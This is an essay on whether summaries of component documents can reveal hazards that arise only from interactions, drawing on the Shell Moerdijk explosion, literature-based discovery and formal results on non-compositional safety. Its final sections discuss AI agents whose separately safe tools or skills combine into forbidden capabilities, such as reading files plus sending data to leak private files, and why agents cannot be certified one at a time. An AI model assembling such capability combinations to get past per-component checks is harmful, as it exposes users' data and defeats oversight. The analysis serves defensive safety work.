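# Whether summaries of component documents can reveal hazards that arise only when components interact

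## Accidents in which no component fails

Safety engineering aims to prevent losses (death, injury, damage) in systems such as chemical plants, aircraft and hospitals. Its basic term is the hazard, a state of a system that leads to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings. A reactor whose contents are heating up out of control is in a hazardous state even if it later cools down and nobody gets hurt. Nancy Leveson of MIT defines the word in much this way in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Leveson also argues that most tools for finding hazards rest on the incomplete assumption that accidents come from parts that break.

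A component failure happens when a part stops doing what its designers intended. A valve sticks, say, or a sensor goes dead. An interaction hazard is a hazard that components produce by acting on one another, and none of them need have failed. (Some may have. Real accidents often mix the two.)

One example in Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook for STPA, a hazard analysis method that starts from the whole system, involves a car rental company in coastal Washington state. The company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. A ferry moves parked cars while their engines are off, so the devices disabled the cars during the crossing, even though neither the devices nor the ferry had malfunctioned. Nobody could drive the cars ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

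A costlier example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to cut the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, which was expected but not mentioned in the software requirements. The software engineers had decided to start the program early to even out the load on the processor. The program picked up the false signal and shut the engines off about 40 metres above the surface.

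People usually record what they know about one part of a system in a component document, a text that describes that part. In a chemical plant, this may be a supplier's safety data sheet for a substance or the work instruction for starting up one unit. Aircraft makers write requirements for a single piece of software and failure analyses of a single braking system. In medicine, the obvious example is the drug label, and in AI the nearest equivalent is a developer's account of one model, with its intended uses and test results. Such documents can be accurate in every line and still omit hazards that arise only when components interact, such as the danger of having a certain anti-theft device on a ferry.

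### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On the evening of 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical complex in Moerdijk, in the southern Netherlands. The fullest account is *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), by the Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid). Leveson later reanalysed the Board's findings in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* to examine why the people and control systems behaved as they did.

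The plant made styrene monomer and propylene oxide, which are used in plastics and many other products. The explosion happened in a unit with two reactors full of catalyst pellets. These small cylinders contained copper, chromium and barium, and sped up a reaction with hydrogen. Liquid trickles down over the pellets in a thin film that carries heat away, and a pellet that stays dry can get very hot. Each reactor empties into a vessel that separates liquid from gas. Surplus gas flows from the second vessel to a flare, which burns it off.

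Shell had shut the plant down on 25 May to put in fresh pellets. To restart the unit, operators had to flush it with ethylbenzene (a flammable liquid that the plant also used as its raw material), circulate clean ethylbenzene, warm it up, and only then let in hydrogen. They never got to the hydrogen. The evening went like this:

- **20:15.** The panel operator started circulating ethylbenzene.
- **20:56.** After about 45 minutes of stable flow, heating began. Almost at once the flow to the second reactor started to swing up and down, which the operators expected from earlier restarts.
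- **About 21:30.** The unit was warming too slowly for the operator, who added heat by hand. It ended up warming faster than the agreed 50°C an hour. The design data gave 30°C.
- **Out of sight.** At about 90°C the ethylbenzene began to react with oxygen bound in the pellets. In the wet zones the liquid carried the heat off. In the dry zones hotspots formed, a further reaction with copper oxide set in at around 180°C, and this gave off gas. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to pick the hotspots up.
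- **22:16.** The liquid in the second separation vessel rose too high, and an automatic protection system closed the connection to the flare so that no liquid could reach the burner. The level soon dropped again. The connection stayed closed, and the gas stayed in.
- **22:48:03.** The first pressure alarm sounded, at 12 bar. The second reactor burst 23 seconds later, and one of the separation vessels followed after another 20 seconds.

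Debris landed up to 800 metres away, and two contractors suffered bruises and burns. A Dutch court later fined Shell for doing too little to prevent the explosion (NL Times, *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion*, 2019).

The unit had to keep liquid out of the flare but still be able to send gas there. Both requirements depended on the same connection, so closing it to block liquid also blocked gas. Leveson says this flaw seems predictable and asks whether anyone had noticed the conflict during design. The pressure relief devices also worked, but their designers had not sized them for such a rapid rise in pressure. Leveson concludes that no physical control failed until the vessels burst.

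That conclusion applies only to equipment. The Dutch Safety Board holds that the operator and the team leader should have stabilized or stopped the process when it kept crossing its limits. Neither had ever restarted this unit after a catalyst change. It is also unclear whether something failed at the flare connection. In the Board's main narrative, the operator had reopened it by hand earlier that evening and did not do so after 22:16. Leveson, working from the same report, describes a programmable controller that reset the system after the first alarm but not after the second, for reasons the Board could not establish, and recommends a close look at the software. If the reset should have been automatic, then something did fail there, but no part malfunctioned in the other half of the accident, the reaction in the pellets.

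Shell believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. The belief went back to 1977, when the company heated ethylbenzene with the catalyst of the time to 130°C in a laboratory and saw no reaction. The pellets in that test lay fully immersed in liquid. Shell later moved to reactors in which the liquid only trickles, and around 2000 it picked an alternative catalyst from a new supplier after tests with no ethylbenzene present. In 2011, according to the Board, the supplier changed its production process. The share of chromium(VI), a form of chromium that makes the pellets give up oxygen more readily, went from between 0.1 and 0.2 percent by weight to as much as 5. (An annex to the same report lists shipments to Shell's plants in Asia with 2.4 to 3.8 percent between 2004 and 2010, so the change may well have come earlier.)

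The supplier did not point out the change because the pellets still met the agreed specification, which covered total chromium but not chromium(VI). The safety data sheet that came with the pellets listed the higher figure, but Shell's staff overlooked it. The data sheet for ethylbenzene contained a warning of violent reactions with strong oxidisers, substances that readily supply oxygen. A company study of dangerous reactions in 2010 and 2011 did not cover whether ethylbenzene and the pellets might react, and no one ran a new laboratory test. KIVI's *Boom what happened* records that Shell's own principal technical safety engineer later told fellow engineers the company had left this reaction out of its test programme because it considered ethylbenzene inert.

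Shell's laboratory tests after the explosion, reported in an annex by the Board, found that all three catalysts Shell had used over the years reacted with ethylbenzene, including the original one. More chromium(VI) made the reaction start more easily, but the 1977 test was probably never a safe basis for calling the liquid inert. Short accounts of the accident tend to blame the new catalyst. KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk* says that an improved catalyst and changes to the plant invalidated the 1977 test. *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure* (Marsh, 2023) contrasts the new pellets with the original catalyst, which it says tests had shown to be inert.

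A runaway reaction at a sister plant in Nanhai, China, in April 2010 had also been a warning. It happened at the same stage of a restart, before any planned use of hydrogen. Temperatures reached at least 685°C, whereas the same type of reactor at Moerdijk had a design temperature of 210°C. There was no explosion, partly because the central pump had stopped, which cut off the supply of ethylbenzene, and partly because the connection to the flare was open again in time. The operators suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators attributed the reaction to a hydrogen leak and did not pursue that suspicion. Leveson mentions similar incidents at other Shell installations; Nanhai is the one the Board describes in detail.

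### Summarizing, synthesizing and analysing

Shell's many documents about this unit included the safety report that Dutch law requires of such plants. The Board describes the report as a summary that covered only the largest hazards and was meant to show the authorities and the neighbours that the company had its risks under control. None of the ten accident scenarios Shell had worked out for the plant involved a reactor explosion. Anyone who took the report for a complete search for hazards would have been falsely reassured. This mistake is easy to make because three quite different kinds of work can each produce a few pages headed "hazards".

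A summary keeps what its writer judges most important in the source, and it is checked against that source. A decent summary of the ethylbenzene data sheet would surely mention that the liquid is flammable, but it might omit the line about strong oxidisers if the writer had no reason to think there was one nearby. Something like this happened at Moerdijk, where efforts to shorten the work instructions lost information. The restart instructions also gave no figure for the flow of nitrogen, which helps to spread the liquid over the pellets, because nobody thought the flow was critical. On the night of the accident it was about 240 kilograms an hour. The design flow was 475, and Shell calculated afterwards that the unit had needed roughly 1,700.

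Synthesizing means building one account out of several documents, matching up their terms and settling their contradictions. This can reveal something new. One of the two data sheets describes a liquid that reacts violently with strong oxidisers, and the other describes a pellet with up to 5 percent chromium(VI). Someone who compares them and knows a little chemistry may suspect that the two should not come into contact while hot. How much of the accident could have been worked out this way is a separate question. A synthesis is still checked against the documents, along with any general knowledge used to connect them.

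Analysing the system means studying the plant itself, with the documents only as evidence. An analyst asks which materials come into contact during the warm-up and where the gas goes if the flare connection closes, even when the answers aren't in any document. The analyst may find that a document is wrong or that someone needs to run a test. Rereading the 1977 result would not have let Shell foresee the reaction, but the Board judged that a basic test at the time of the process changes would have.

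The difference would matter less if somebody could read and consider all the documents together. A good team perhaps can for one unit of one plant. But Leveson points out that technical systems now commonly contain millions of lines of software, and the component documents for a large system soon exceed what any person could read. A language model, a program that processes and produces text, could be given the documents and asked to write an overview that people use to make decisions. If the model only shortens each document in turn, the overview may be correct throughout and still not mention parked cars on ferries. Its readers could not easily notice the omission, because the overview would look the same whether the hazard did not exist or nobody had looked for it.

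Suppose that a person or a language model has one accurate document about each component of a system, and no other access to the system. Can summaries of those documents reveal a hazard that arises only when the components interact, and that none of the documents describes? Where summaries fail, which of these hazards can synthesis or analysis reveal, and which stay hidden because the documents don't contain the facts needed to find them?

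## What a set of documents implies without stating it

A sceptic can answer the question about summaries without looking at a single accident:

1. A faithful summary contains only what its sources contain.
2. None of the sources contains the interaction hazard.
3. So no faithful summary of those sources contains it.

People make a looser version of this argument when they say that a language model "only recombines" text somebody has already written.

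The conclusion would follow if "contains" meant the same thing in both premises. If it means "states", the second premise is true, because it describes the case at issue, but the first becomes a rule that hardly anyone applies to summaries. For example, when an accident log lists three fires in January and four in February, a summary that gives seven for the two months is faithful, even though that total appears nowhere in the log. If "contains" means "implies", the first premise becomes reasonable, but the second no longer follows from the fact that nobody wrote the hazard down. The sceptic would also have to show that the sources don't imply it.

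The phrase "none of the sources" is also a problem, because several documents can together imply something that none of them implies alone. The first premise is about the sources as a set and the second is about each source separately, so the argument fails even if the sceptic means "implies" throughout.

Sceptics who doubt that summaries can reveal interaction hazards are partly right. If somebody summarizes each document separately, no single summary will contain a hazard that only the whole set implies. A person who reads all the summaries might still work it out, provided the summaries keep the necessary sentences. The sceptics are entirely right about hazards that even the whole set doesn't imply.

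### Four classes of hazard

How much this concedes depends on how interaction hazards relate to the documents that people have. There are four classes:

- Stated: one document describes the hazard, or at least implies it without help from the others.
- Jointly implied: the documents imply the hazard together, and no single document does.
- Implied with a linking rule: the documents don't imply the hazard by themselves, but they do once somebody adds a general fact from outside, such as a rule of chemistry.
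- Not implied: the documents leave the matter open even for a reader who knows all the relevant science. Somebody has to run a test or a simulation, or watch the system at work.

A linking rule must be general, and people must have reasons to accept it that don't depend on the case at hand. Otherwise, "if all these documents are true, the hazard exists" would count as a linking rule, and every real hazard would follow from any set of documents.

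Two drug labels can together imply an interaction that neither states. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, including those that break down drugs in the body. Suppose one drug's label includes the sentence "this drug blocks enzyme E", and another's includes "enzyme E clears this drug from the body", but neither label names the other drug.

Anyone who reads both labels can conclude that the first drug blocks the enzyme that clears the second. This is a joint implication because it takes no pharmacology, only the assumption that "E" means the same enzyme on both labels. To recognize the hazard, a reader also needs the rule that a drug builds up in the body when something blocks the enzyme that clears it. Pharmacists know this rule and its exceptions, such as drugs that can also leave through the kidneys. The reader also has to know that too much of the second drug is dangerous,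 but that is probably on its label under "overdose".

The hazard follows from the two labels if we add a linking rule, that a drug can build up when the enzyme that clears it is blocked. This is not enough to work out how large the build-up will be in a particular patient who takes both drugs every day. That depends on the doses, how completely the first drug blocks the enzyme, and what other routes the second drug has out of the body. If nobody has measured the build-up, readers can't get the figure from any document. If the manufacturer later adds a warning to one label that names the other drug, that label will state the hazard directly.

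To identify the hazard, a reader needs to know how the first drug affects enzyme E, not only that both labels mention it. If the first drug made E work faster, the second would leave the body too quickly, and the danger would be that the treatment stopped working. A reader who only matched words would find the connection but could easily predict the opposite hazard.

### Distributed knowledge

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) studies networks of processors that each have their own memory. It defines a group as having distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact. For example, if one member knows ψ and another knows that ψ implies φ, the group has distributed knowledge of φ. The paper uses D for this condition and S for the stronger condition that some member already knows φ.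 For a set of documents, a joint implication is a fact that follows from the documents together (D holds) but not from any one of them alone (S does not).

One of their examples is deadlock, an interaction hazard that in its simplest form involves two programs. The first has locked file X and is waiting for file Y, and the second has locked Y and is waiting for X, so neither will ever continue. Each program is doing what its programmers intended, and either log on its own looks like ordinary waiting. Only the two logs together imply that the system has stopped for good.

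The standard textbook on the subject, *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995) by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, defines distributed knowledge in terms of possible states of the world. Each member of a group can rule out some states. When the members pool what they know, the only states that remain are those that none of them can rule out. The group has distributed knowledge of φ if φ is true in every remaining state. If a hazard is present in some remaining states and absent in others, the group can't determine whether it exists by pooling what its members know.

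Halpern and Moses's definition fits documents imperfectly in two ways. It counts only true things as knowledge, but documents can be wrong. It also ignores the effort of finding connections. It describes what somebody who knew everything in the documents would know, but in practice somebody has to notice that two particular sentences belong together. A set of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

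Effort is relevant to an old objection that deduction yields nothing new because the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion. This is correct if new information means ruling out possibilities, since the conclusion rules out no state of the world that the premises hadn't already ruled out. By that definition, mathematical theorems provide no new information either.

People can learn something new by reasoning, as Halpern and Moses show with a well-known puzzle. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both could already see, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Each child then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes. So when the father asks again, both say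 yes. With three muddy children it takes three rounds, and so on. The father's statement is necessary because without it, neither child could be sure that the other knew there was any mud. Each child learns about their own forehead without a mirror, by reasoning from what others say, even though the other child could see the mud all along.

Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for when a fact goes from being distributed knowledge in a group to being known by at least one member. Their example is detecting a deadlock. An operator who learns that two programs have locked each other out can act on it, so the deadlock seems to count as a new finding even though the logs already implied it.

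### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Most documents in a real set don't fit together as neatly as ψ and "ψ implies φ". The best-known case of someone using outside knowledge to join separate texts comes from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold.

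According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, Swanson worked by hand through the titles of articles on Raynaud's disease and on fish oil. Some articles on Raynaud's reported that patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped easily, and stiff red blood cells. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later software tool for the same kind of search, mentions only "a few" such reports on thick blood and stiff cells. Other articles, which did not mention Raynaud's, reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. No study had connected fish oil with Raynaud's. Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge", and *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists several more that Swanson proposed, including a link between magnesium and migraine.

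The method became known as the ABC model. Some texts connect A (fish oil) with B (blood thickness), others connect B with C (Raynaud's), and the searcher proposes a connection between A and C. In closed discovery, the searcher starts with both A and C and looks for a B that connects them. In open discovery, the searcher starts with only A or only C and looks for the other.

The conclusion about fish oil does not follow from the articles, even taken together. Thick blood might be a result of Raynaud's disease rather than a cause, in which case thinning it would do little good. To reach the conclusion, Swanson had to assume, roughly, that improving blood flow relieves circulatory disorders. That assumption holds often enough to be worth acting on, but it has enough exceptions that fish oil still has to be tested in a trial.

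*Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) reports that clinical research later confirmed the suggestion that fish oil could help people with Raynaud's. "Confirmed" seems a bit strong, because in a trial of 32 patients by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for people with the primary form of the disease, but not for people whose Raynaud's came with another illness. Much the same reasoning has done worse for intermittent claudication, in which narrowed arteries cause leg pain during walking. Fish oil has a plausible mechanism there too, and some older studies found improvements in blood thickness. *Nutritional Interventions for Patients with Intermittent Claudication* describes a trial in which 80 patients took 4.4 grams of fish oil a day or a placebo for a month. The arteries of the fish oil group widened no better than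 those of the placebo group, and a three-month follow-up trial found no clear benefit for walking. No one could have learned from reading alone that fish oil would help in one disorder and apparently not in the other.

Critics have focused on how many other connections the method produces. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* started from Raynaud's disease and ranked everything that shared intermediate terms with it. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared terms and 1,512th by a statistical measure of how strongly the terms are associated. Magnesium ranked higher for migraine, at 166th and 458th. These rankings show how far down the list someone would have to work if they started from the disease alone, an approach called open discovery. They don't show that Swanson was lucky, because, as the article points out, he hadn't used open discovery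 in these cases.

*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* tried to shorten the list, using only records from before 1986. Of 1,852 intermediate concepts, its main analysis counted 148 as useful, or 8 percent, and fish oil ranked 141st. A trained classifier, combined with a filter on the types of concept and a different ranking rule, cut the intermediate concepts to 47 and brought fish oil up to 45th, but a doctor would still have had to look into 44 other ideas first. According to the 2025 review, such systems have depended on fixed medical vocabularies, which steer them towards well-covered subjects, and on experts to check the results at several stages.

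Language models change how the software makes connections. Older programs mostly counted which terms occurred together or ranked pairs of terms, so they had the same problem as a reader who only matches enzyme names. *HypER* (2025) presents a small language model, with 3.8 billion parameters, that checks whether the findings in a chain of papers really depend on one another, then writes a hypothesis based on that chain. The paper compares it with three other systems, all built on models that are larger or of unspecified size, and none of them makes this check. *FIG-MAC* (2026) has several language model agents work together on hypotheses. It also warns that such systems may still retrieve a biased selection of papers and choose their evidence badly, which limits how new, sound and varied their hypotheses are. Other researchers have begun to build benchmarks for this ability, such as *BioVerge*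 (2025), which tests agents that propose biomedical hypotheses and evaluate their own work.

A language model can do more of the work of connecting papers than Swanson's successors could with word counts, and its training gives it many rules for linking findings. It still can't connect a paper that the search step failed to retrieve, and even a well-argued chain of findings must still be tested in a trial.

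### When somebody has to run the system

Even a complete description of a system can fail to reveal what the system will do. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers systems of many small parts, with rules that determine how each part's state changes from one moment to the next. Bedau calls a large-scale property of such a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules and the external conditions "but only by simulation". Simulation here means applying the rules repeatedly, working through every intermediate state.

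Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive. There are no other rules. One starting pattern, the R pentomino, has only five living cells, and it spreads out irregularly and throws off smaller patterns that travel away across the grid. Does it go on growing forever? Bedau knew of no way to answer except to run it. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

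Anyone can read this system's complete documentation in under a minute, but neither a summary nor a careful synthesis of it would include the number 1,103.

Strictly speaking, the documentation does imply the number. Bedau insists that the derivation exists whether or not anyone has found it, and that any derivation has to be a simulation, even for a being that calculates vastly faster than people do. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* mentions Wilson's 2013 objection that weak emergence can only be about what people are able to know. The dispute makes little difference to readers of documents, because their concern is what they can find out. But it does show that the hazards called "not implied" above are of two kinds. Sometimes the documents determine the answer, and somebody with a computer could find it without visiting the plant. In other cases the documents lack a fact about the world,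 such as the temperature at which two substances begin to react, and no computation on the documents alone will produce it.

The fluctuating flow of ethylbenzene at Moerdijk is perhaps an example of the first kind. The second reactor needed a steady flow of about 22 tons an hour, but the flow dropped to almost nothing twice in the last hour before the explosion. Leveson quotes the reasons it was hard to control. The process software coupled the controls, so adjusting the temperature of a liquid flow also changed its volume. The liquid level in the first reactor's separation vessel affected the flow to the second reactor. The pipes to the two reactors joined, and a single powerful pump served the whole unit with its valves almost shut. An engineer with the drawings could have guessed that the flow might fluctuate, but somebody would probably have had to simulate the restart or look closely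 at records of earlier ones to find out that it could nearly stop.

### The causes at Moerdijk

The other causes of the explosion are spread across all four classes. The table applies to a hypothetical reader who had every relevant document that existed before June 2014.

| What the reader would have had to realize | Where the facts were | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor of this type can overheat out of control during a restart | Shell's investigation of the 2010 incident in Nanhai | Stated |
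| The designers had underestimated how hot such a reactor could get | The design estimate and the Nanhai investigation | Jointly implied |
| Closing the flare connection to keep liquid out also traps gas | The description of the protection system and the route of the gas | Jointly implied |
| Ethylbenzene might react with the pellets | The two safety data sheets, plus some chemistry | Implied with a linking rule |
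| The flow to the second reactor could almost stop | The design of the pump, pipes and controls | Not implied without a simulation or past records |
| The reaction would begin at about 90°C and run away in dry zones | No document | Not implied without a test |

The designers' underestimate of a runaway reaction is the clearest case of two documents that nobody compared. Leveson reports that they expected a runaway to cause a build-up of at most a few bar and about 74°C, too little to open the pressure relief valve. They therefore set up the emergency system to lower the pressure over half an hour, and only if an operator started it by hand. The runaway at Nanhai had gone hundreds of degrees beyond that, but nobody at Shell reconsidered the design because of it. Moerdijk itself had also had a runaway in 1999, a month after the plant first started up, when too much hydrogen entered too quickly.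 Shell added temperature protection but continued to maintain that a runaway could not happen in these reactors.

Which of these classes a fact belongs to depends on which documents are in the set. On the night of the explosion, the operators had work instructions that their colleagues had based largely on the 2011 version, which came from the 2007 version. The instructions omitted the nitrogen flow, the heating rate given in the design data, and the six hours of circulation needed to wet the pellets properly. Nobody could have worked out from the instructions alone that 45 minutes was too short. All three requirements existed elsewhere at Shell, and the design limits were in a design book, but the colleagues had not used it because they found it too detailed and hard to follow. If the missing material is added to the set, a reader can look up what nobody could infer from the instructions.

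The reaction between ethylbenzene and the pellets is a similar case. The table lists it as needing the linking rule that chromium compounds like those in the pellets can oxidise liquids like ethylbenzene. But Shell's study of dangerous reactions in 2010 and 2011 also drew on specialist literature, which listed reactions between many hydrocarbons (the family that includes ethylbenzene) and the chromium oxide in the catalyst. If the set includes this literature, the linking rule is in one of the documents, and the suspicion becomes a joint implication. Anyone who designs such a plant today and has the accident report has a document that states the hazard.

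The Dutch Safety Board also lists other signals from which it thinks Shell could have inferred that a reaction was possible. For instance, in letters in 2010 and 2013 the catalyst's manufacturer recommended treating the catalyst with hydrogen in gas, whereas Shell did it in liquid ethylbenzene. The letters are weak evidence, because the manufacturer did not rule out other methods and told Shell to heed its own company's procedures, and a supplier can have many reasons to prefer gas. They might have led a suspicious engineer to ask why the manufacturer recommended gas, but they don't imply a reaction, even if we add a linking rule that a chemist would accept.

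People easily overrate such clues after an accident. Leveson warns that they can then see which piece of information was critical, but that identifying it beforehand is difficult and usually impossible. Hindsight also affects the table, because whoever fills it in already knows which sentences to pick out of thousands of pages.

A larger set isn't always better, either. In logic, an extra document can never remove an implication, but it can contradict the others, as the report of the 1977 test did at Moerdijk. A contradictory set formally implies every sentence, which makes its implications useless. Anyone who accepted both the 1977 test and the specialist literature had to decide which applied to the new pellets. Leveson reports that the people who did the 2010–2011 study had current data on the catalyst, a safety data sheet and the specialist literature. They missed the conflict because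 they already believed they knew the answer. According to KIVI, one lesson Shell's own safety engineer drew from the accident was that design teams must let outsiders help review their test programmes.

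## Why safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Engineers usually divide the work on a large system, examine each component separately and then combine the results. This works for some properties, such as weight. Someone could find an aircraft's total weight by weighing each part and adding the results, without knowing how the parts fit together.

Leveson and Thomas list four conditions that must hold before this approach is reliable:

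- Each component operates independently.
- Each component behaves the same way alone as it does in the system.
- There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
- Analysts can examine interactions two at a time and then combine the results.

They accept that these conditions were true, or close enough, for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build. Leveson argues in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* that the conditions no longer hold for systems that are tightly coupled, highly automated and full of software. Each condition can fail in a way that someone studying a single component would miss.

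Multiplying the failure rates of separate parts understates the risk when one failure causes another. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Valves should then have opened to let fans clear the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the valves' control system. Suppose that smoke removal, tested separately, fails one time in 1,000. An analyst who assumed the two failures were independent would multiply the figures and expect smoke to stay in the aircraft once in 10 billion flight hours. If a battery malfunction always cuts the power, smoke will stay once in 10 million flight hours, even if the battery maker's estimate is right.

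A flight simulator at the University of Graz has the same rudder pedals as the certified aircraft, but the pedals break only in the simulator. Its software doesn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots brake harder and for longer. A bench test would find no fault in the pedals, because on their own they behave the same as the aircraft's.

An analyst who studies one component while holding another fixed can't capture feedback between them. When a Tupolev landed in Moscow in 2012, its thrust reversers, which turn engine power into braking, would not deploy until switches registered weight on the wheels. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, which left the switches off. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy and had little runway left, so they raised the engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway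 embankment. The pilots and the aircraft were reacting to each other, so studying either one with the other held fixed would miss how the accident developed.

Examining components in pairs can miss a hazard that requires three of them. In a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software had a feature, apparently unknown to everyone involved, that substituted another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. This could not have happened if the software feature, the antenna or the live missile had been absent, so an analyst who considered them two at a time would have missed the hazard.

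### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a theorem about cases like these. Spera writes about AI agents that combine several tools, but the theorem applies to any system that fits the model.

The model has a set V of capabilities, such as searching for flights or querying a database. Each rule has a set of preconditions S and a set of effects T, and it adds everything in T only when every capability in S is present. Some capabilities are forbidden.

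The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. More exactly, it is the smallest set that contains A and to which no rule can add anything. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The theorem is that two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe. Three capabilities are enough to prove it. Let V = {u₁, u₂, f}, where f is forbidden, and let the only rule be {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Then:

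- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

This happens only because the rule requires both preconditions. If every rule had a single precondition, f would trace back, one rule at a time, to a single capability in the starting set. One of the two original sets would have contained that capability, making that set unsafe by itself.

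Spera acknowledges that the idea is old. Logicians know it from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions that are harmless on their own. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) also mentions earlier software engineering research, including work on "feature interaction" and on faults that occur only with particular combinations of settings.

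Spera also says that no "pairwise" model can represent the failure, meaning that a diagram of arrows from one capability to another can't express a joint precondition. Testing components in pairs would still reveal f, because u₁ and u₂ would be tested together. Pairwise testing fails when a rule has three preconditions in three different components, as in the missile case. Similarly, tests of nine components at a time would miss a rule with ten preconditions in ten different components.

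*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a related proof that agents cannot always be certified one at a time. Suppose there is a list of approved agents such that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on the list. Let α₁ be dangerous only with β₁, and α₂ only with β₂. Since α₁ and β₂ are safe together, both must be on the list. α₂ and β₁ must be on it for the same reason. But then α₁ and β₁ are both on the list, even though they are dangerous together.

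The word "exactly" is essential here. An authority could avoid every dangerous pair by banning α₁ and α₂, although it would then also reject some safe pairs. Similarly, Spera's claim that better component design can't fix the problem seems too strong. If no component is allowed to have u₁, no combination of them can reach f. The drawbacks are that u₁ may be useful and that somebody has to know the rule to ban the right thing.

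### Working out a closure by hand

A much simplified version of the Moerdijk explosion needs only three rules:

1. Hot ethylbenzene and oxidising pellets → gas
2. High liquid level → closed flare connection
3. Gas and closed flare connection → excessive pressure (forbidden)

To find the closure, apply every rule whose preconditions are all present, add the effects, and repeat until a round adds nothing.

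| Starting set | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot ethylbenzene, oxidising pellets | Gas | Nothing | Safe |
| High liquid level | Closed flare connection | Nothing | Safe |
| All three | Gas, closed flare connection | Excessive pressure | Unsafe |

Neither precondition of the third rule is in any of the starting sets, so someone who only compared those sets with a list of known dangerous combinations would miss the hazard. Longer chains work the same way. In Spera's own example, a travel-booking agent starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile, and reaches all twelve in five rounds.

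A computer can do this quickly even for large systems. For each rule, the program keeps a count of the preconditions still missing. When a new capability appears, the program lowers the count for every rule that needs it, and a rule fires when its count reaches zero. The work grows in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of preconditions in a rule. With 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules of up to five preconditions, the program needs about 51,000 steps, which take a fraction of a second.

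Listing every dangerous combination in advance can take much longer because there may be so many. If a forbidden capability has 20 preconditions and each can come from either of two components, there are over a million ways to reach it.

### How common joint preconditions are

Joint preconditions are common when AI agents use tools. Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint precondition in 383 of them (42.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 39.4 to 45.8). The rate was 47.4 percent in one benchmark and 36.5 percent in the other.

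This doesn't mean that 42.6 percent of the sequences were dangerous, because most joint preconditions are harmless. The travel agent, for example, can book a flight only after it has compared prices and checked the visa rules. To estimate how often combinations cause harm, we would need to know which rules lead to something forbidden and how often different components supply their preconditions.

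The count is also somewhat uncertain. For the first benchmark, an automatic procedure inferred the dependencies. Two people then labelled a tenth of the sequences by hand and mostly agreed with each other. Spera hasn't yet measured how often the procedure misses real dependencies or infers false ones, but plans to do so on two further benchmarks.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) comes closer to measuring danger. It studies "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities, using a scanner that checks for ten forbidden patterns. One pattern is the ability to both read files and send data over a network, which could let an agent leak private files. The scanner flagged 47,075 of 211,575 pairs (22 percent), although the skills in each pair had passed separately. Based on a human audit of 200 cases, the paper estimates that only 18.2 percent of the matches were valid. If that rate also holds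 for pairs, about 4 percent of all pairs are a real problem, though this figure is rough because one pair can match several patterns.

### What the theorem leaves open

Spera's theorem shows that a whole can be unsafe even when each part is safe. It does not rule out computing the hazard from descriptions of the parts, and the proof itself computes it from two capabilities and a rule. If the documents include the rule, they jointly imply f, and the closure procedure will find it.

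*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* similarly concedes that a monitor that could read every agent's context would reduce the problem of several agents to the problem of one. The practical obstacle is that the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety checks.

The procedure is only as reliable as its rules. Shell's belief that ethylbenzene was inert amounts to deleting the first rule from the Moerdijk example. Without that rule, even the closure of all three starting conditions doesn't contain excessive pressure, so the procedure classifies the system as safe, and nothing in the result shows that a rule is missing.

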